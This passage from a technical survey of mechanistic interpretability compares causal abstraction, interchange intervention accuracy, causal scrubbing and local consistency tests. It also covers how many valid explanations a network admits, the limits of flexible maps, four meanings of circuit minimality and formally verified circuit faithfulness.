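Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It receives four shapes and outputs True if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. The proposed algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first two match) and Y₂ (whether the last two match), then outputs True if they are equal. Four neurons supposedly hold Y₁ and four others Y₂.

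| Run | Shapes | Y₁ | Y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | Square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | Same as base | True | True | True |

When the researchers copy the values of the four Y₂ neurons from the source run into the base run, the network outputs True, as predicted. Without this change, it outputs False on both inputs, so the copying didn't simply carry over the source's answer.

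The algorithm counts as a faithful simplification if such predictions hold for every permitted intervention. Researchers match each variable of the algorithm H to its own group of neurons in the network L, and may leave other neurons unmatched. A map τ translates activations into values of the variables, and a map ω translates interventions. For every intervention i, the requirement is

τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

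Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The hand-built network has only 81 possible inputs, so Geiger and colleagues could check this for every combination, including the 531,441 ways to choose a base input and separate source inputs for Y₁ and Y₂.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. Showing that also requires matching each variable to its own neurons.

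For larger networks, researchers usually sample interventions and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. This measure compares only outputs, so an algorithm with several intermediate variables can score 100% without meeting the full requirement.

### Tests that disagree

A related test, the locally consistent abstraction, checks each step of the algorithm separately. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's values at every step. For each part of the network, mapping its inputs and then applying the corresponding step of the algorithm must give the same value as running the part and then mapping its output. The test doesn't track how a change affects the rest of the network.

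These tests can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a network adds two digits. Parts A and B both receive the pair of digits. A passes the first digit to part C, B passes the second, and C adds them. A false explanation is that A and B each pass on the whole pair, and C sums each pair and averages the two results. On an ordinary run the two pairs are identical, so the explanation predicts the right answer.

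Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to an explanation in which every part of the network carries the whole input, because the only permitted swap is then to replace an activation with itself.

An interchange intervention shows that the explanation is wrong. If the base is (3, 4) and B's activation comes from (1, 5), the network outputs 3 + 5 = 8, but the explanation predicts the average of 7 and 6, which is 6.5. Full causal abstraction and the local test also reject the explanation, because A outputs 3 for both (3, 4) and (3, 9), so no map can recover the whole pair from A's output.

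Two other cases divide the tests differently:

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange accuracy | Full causal abstraction | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part carries the whole input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mentions only one of two duplicate mechanisms | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
| Includes an invented step that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

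An example for the second row is a network that computes a sum twice and averages the results. Either copy predicts the output on ordinary inputs, so the local test may accept an explanation that mentions just one. The other tests can change one copy without the other, which gives an average that the explanation doesn't predict. An example for the third row is a network that always outputs 5, with an explanation that includes the false claim that one part checks whether the input is prime. Tests that compare only outputs can't detect this error.

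Causal scrubbing can also be the strictest test, because it gives every path its own copy of the input. If B feeds both C and D, and C also feeds D, ordinary swaps at B and C can bring at most two different inputs to D. Scrubbing can bring three, and an explanation may fail only when all three are mixed. But scrubbing compares averages, so it can accept explanations whose errors cancel out.

How strict a test should be depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of a network's behavior on ordinary inputs may not need to include a duplicate mechanism, but an explanation used to predict what happens after part of the network is disabled must include it, as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit show.

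### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

In one study, 85 circuits each did a task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Reading each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

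A neuron's activations can be compatible with two readings of what it computes. Suppose a neuron outputs x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. It is an OR gate if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might carry them out. XOR can be computed in more than one way. For example, "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x" give the same answers through different steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

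The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the count, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

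These counts somewhat overstate the problem for circuits. A circuit counted if it gave the right answers, even if it contained unnecessary parts. Tests of minimality and completeness would rule some of these circuits out. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because each correctly predicted the effects of interventions as well as the ordinary outputs.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation helps people predict and control the network. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They also suggest combining several criteria and requiring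 a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

Méloux and colleagues studied networks far smaller than language models, which may not have the same problem. They respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### When the map does the work

In the shape example, each variable corresponds to particular neurons. But trained networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers may first recode a layer's activations into new variables, swap some of those, and convert the result back into activations. The more flexible the recoding, the easier it is to make an algorithm fit.

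Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe two circuits that give the same output for every four-bit input. The first computes Y₁ (whether the first two bits match) and Y₂ (whether the last two match), then outputs whether Y₁ equals Y₂. The second computes Y₁ and, separately, computes the final answer D directly from all four bits, then copies D to the output. The second circuit has no part that holds Y₂.

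But Y₂ is true exactly when Y₁ and D are equal. A map that replaces D with the result of comparing D with Y₁ turns the second circuit into the first, so every intervention has the predicted effect. To "set Y₂ to true", the map computes which value of D would give the right output and puts that value into the circuit. The comparison of Y₁ with Y₂ therefore happens in the map, although according to the explanation it happens in the circuit.

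Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
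- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can match a set of activations to the input that produced it and return the values the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, it can output activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether they could find one in practice. For the IOI task, the algorithm they tested had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. In Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, flexible maps achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy even when the weights were random. A model with random weights can't do the task, so a perfect score with such a map is not evidence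 that the model uses the algorithm.

In the 410-million-parameter model, by contrast, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once training was complete, so a good score with them reflected something the model had learned. Even the flexible maps failed to fit one algorithm, on a task like the one with the shapes. The algorithm was supposed to store the first of the four inputs, and accuracy stayed around 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to maps that were still not flexible enough.

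A natural response is therefore to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues deliberately left this assumption out of their theory because they wanted experiments to determine which way of dividing up a network is useful. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. They compare the problem to an older, unresolved debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network.

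Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest settling such questions by how well an explanation generalizes and predicts. This would help detect a map that has only memorized its training examples, but Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on interventions not used in training and still got perfect scores from random networks. The explanation would therefore have to predict something more demanding than new examples of the same kind.

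*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can join causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps increase the risk. In a test on subject-verb agreement, for example, they could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Parasite Features* still recommends expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check for these false pathways.

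The original tests of the IOI circuit replaced the outputs of whole heads and didn't train a map, so the theorem doesn't directly undermine them. Causal scrubbing doesn't train a map either, but it lets researchers redraw the network's graph, so it can be similarly unclear whether a hypothesis still describes the original computation.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Requiring a circuit to be minimal would eliminate some of the competing explanations, but researchers use the word in several ways. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four of them with a network that receives two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six parts compute:

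- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The network combines all six values with XOR, written ⊕. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, and the output is x₂.

| Type of minimality | Requirement for a circuit that gives the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
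| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

(For the quasi-minimal case, the paper uses v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so that set is locally minimal too.)

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ outputs x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, which equals x₂. Removing either v₂ or v₃ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, and removing v₁ leaves 0, so each part seems necessary. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves x₂, the right answer. Testing one part at a time won't reveal that this pair is unnecessary.

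Both parts would also pass Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, which requires only that removing each part make a difference after some chosen set of other parts has been removed. The same problem can arise in a trained network when one part raises a score and another lowers it by the same amount.

Hadad and colleagues prove that, in infinitely many networks, a search that removes one part at a time can get stuck this way. The search is certain to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property they call monotonicity. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't have this property. In the IOI task, for example, the 26-head circuit matched the model less closely than the 13-head one.

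### Guarantees over a range of inputs

A faithfulness score usually comes from a sample of inputs, so a circuit might fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's for every input in a continuous range, such as all images whose pixels each differ only slightly from a given image's. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives the same input, then use existing verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs.

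They tested this on four small image-processing networks. For comparison, they ran the same search using only sampled images, then checked whether the resulting circuits were faithful over the full range.

| Network's task | Parts in the network | Circuits from sampling that held over the range | Average circuit size, sampled and proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
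| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits found with proofs held in every case, as the method requires, and were only slightly larger. Searches based on sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues obtained similar guarantees for the ablation itself, proving that a circuit works with any activations the rest of the network could produce over a range of inputs. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed that check.

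Each guarantee covered only inputs close to three images, usually from the same class, not the whole task. When the researchers allowed changes five times as large to the handwritten digits, the average circuit grew from about 16 neurons to 29, which was most of the network. Such a proof also doesn't identify what the parts compute or rule out another circuit with the same guarantee.

Combining the guarantees for inputs and ablations can make faithfulness monotonic, so that a simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit. But this requires that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. This is demanding because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

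### The cost of certainty

The stronger the form of minimality, the more circuits a researcher has to check. Hadad and colleagues give the approximate number of checks for three kinds of search in a network with n parts. The last column shows these numbers for 32,000 parts, roughly the number of edges in GPT-2 small.

| Search | Number of checks | With 32,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving, which finds a quasi-minimal circuit | log₂ n | 15 |
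| One pass that tries to remove each part | n | 32,000 |
| Repeated passes, which find a locally minimal circuit | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 512 million |

Finding the smallest circuit by brute force can require checking up to 2ⁿ subsets. Hadad and colleagues reduce the work by looking for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal makes every circuit fail. If faithfulness is monotonic, a working circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest working circuit. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs on the handwritten digits, an ordinary search had already found a circuit of that size, which proved that no smaller circuit would work.

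Choosing the smallest such collection is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, though modern software can often do it in practice. Each proof of faithfulness also takes a lot of computation. Exact verification is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear functions, and Hadad and colleagues had to limit each attempt to 45 seconds of search. For the 72-part network, finding a circuit took about 41 seconds per part.

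Verification software can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers are still very hard to verify. Hadad and colleagues proved circuits faithful in networks with between 8 and 72 parts, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, not counting its MLPs or the connections between them.
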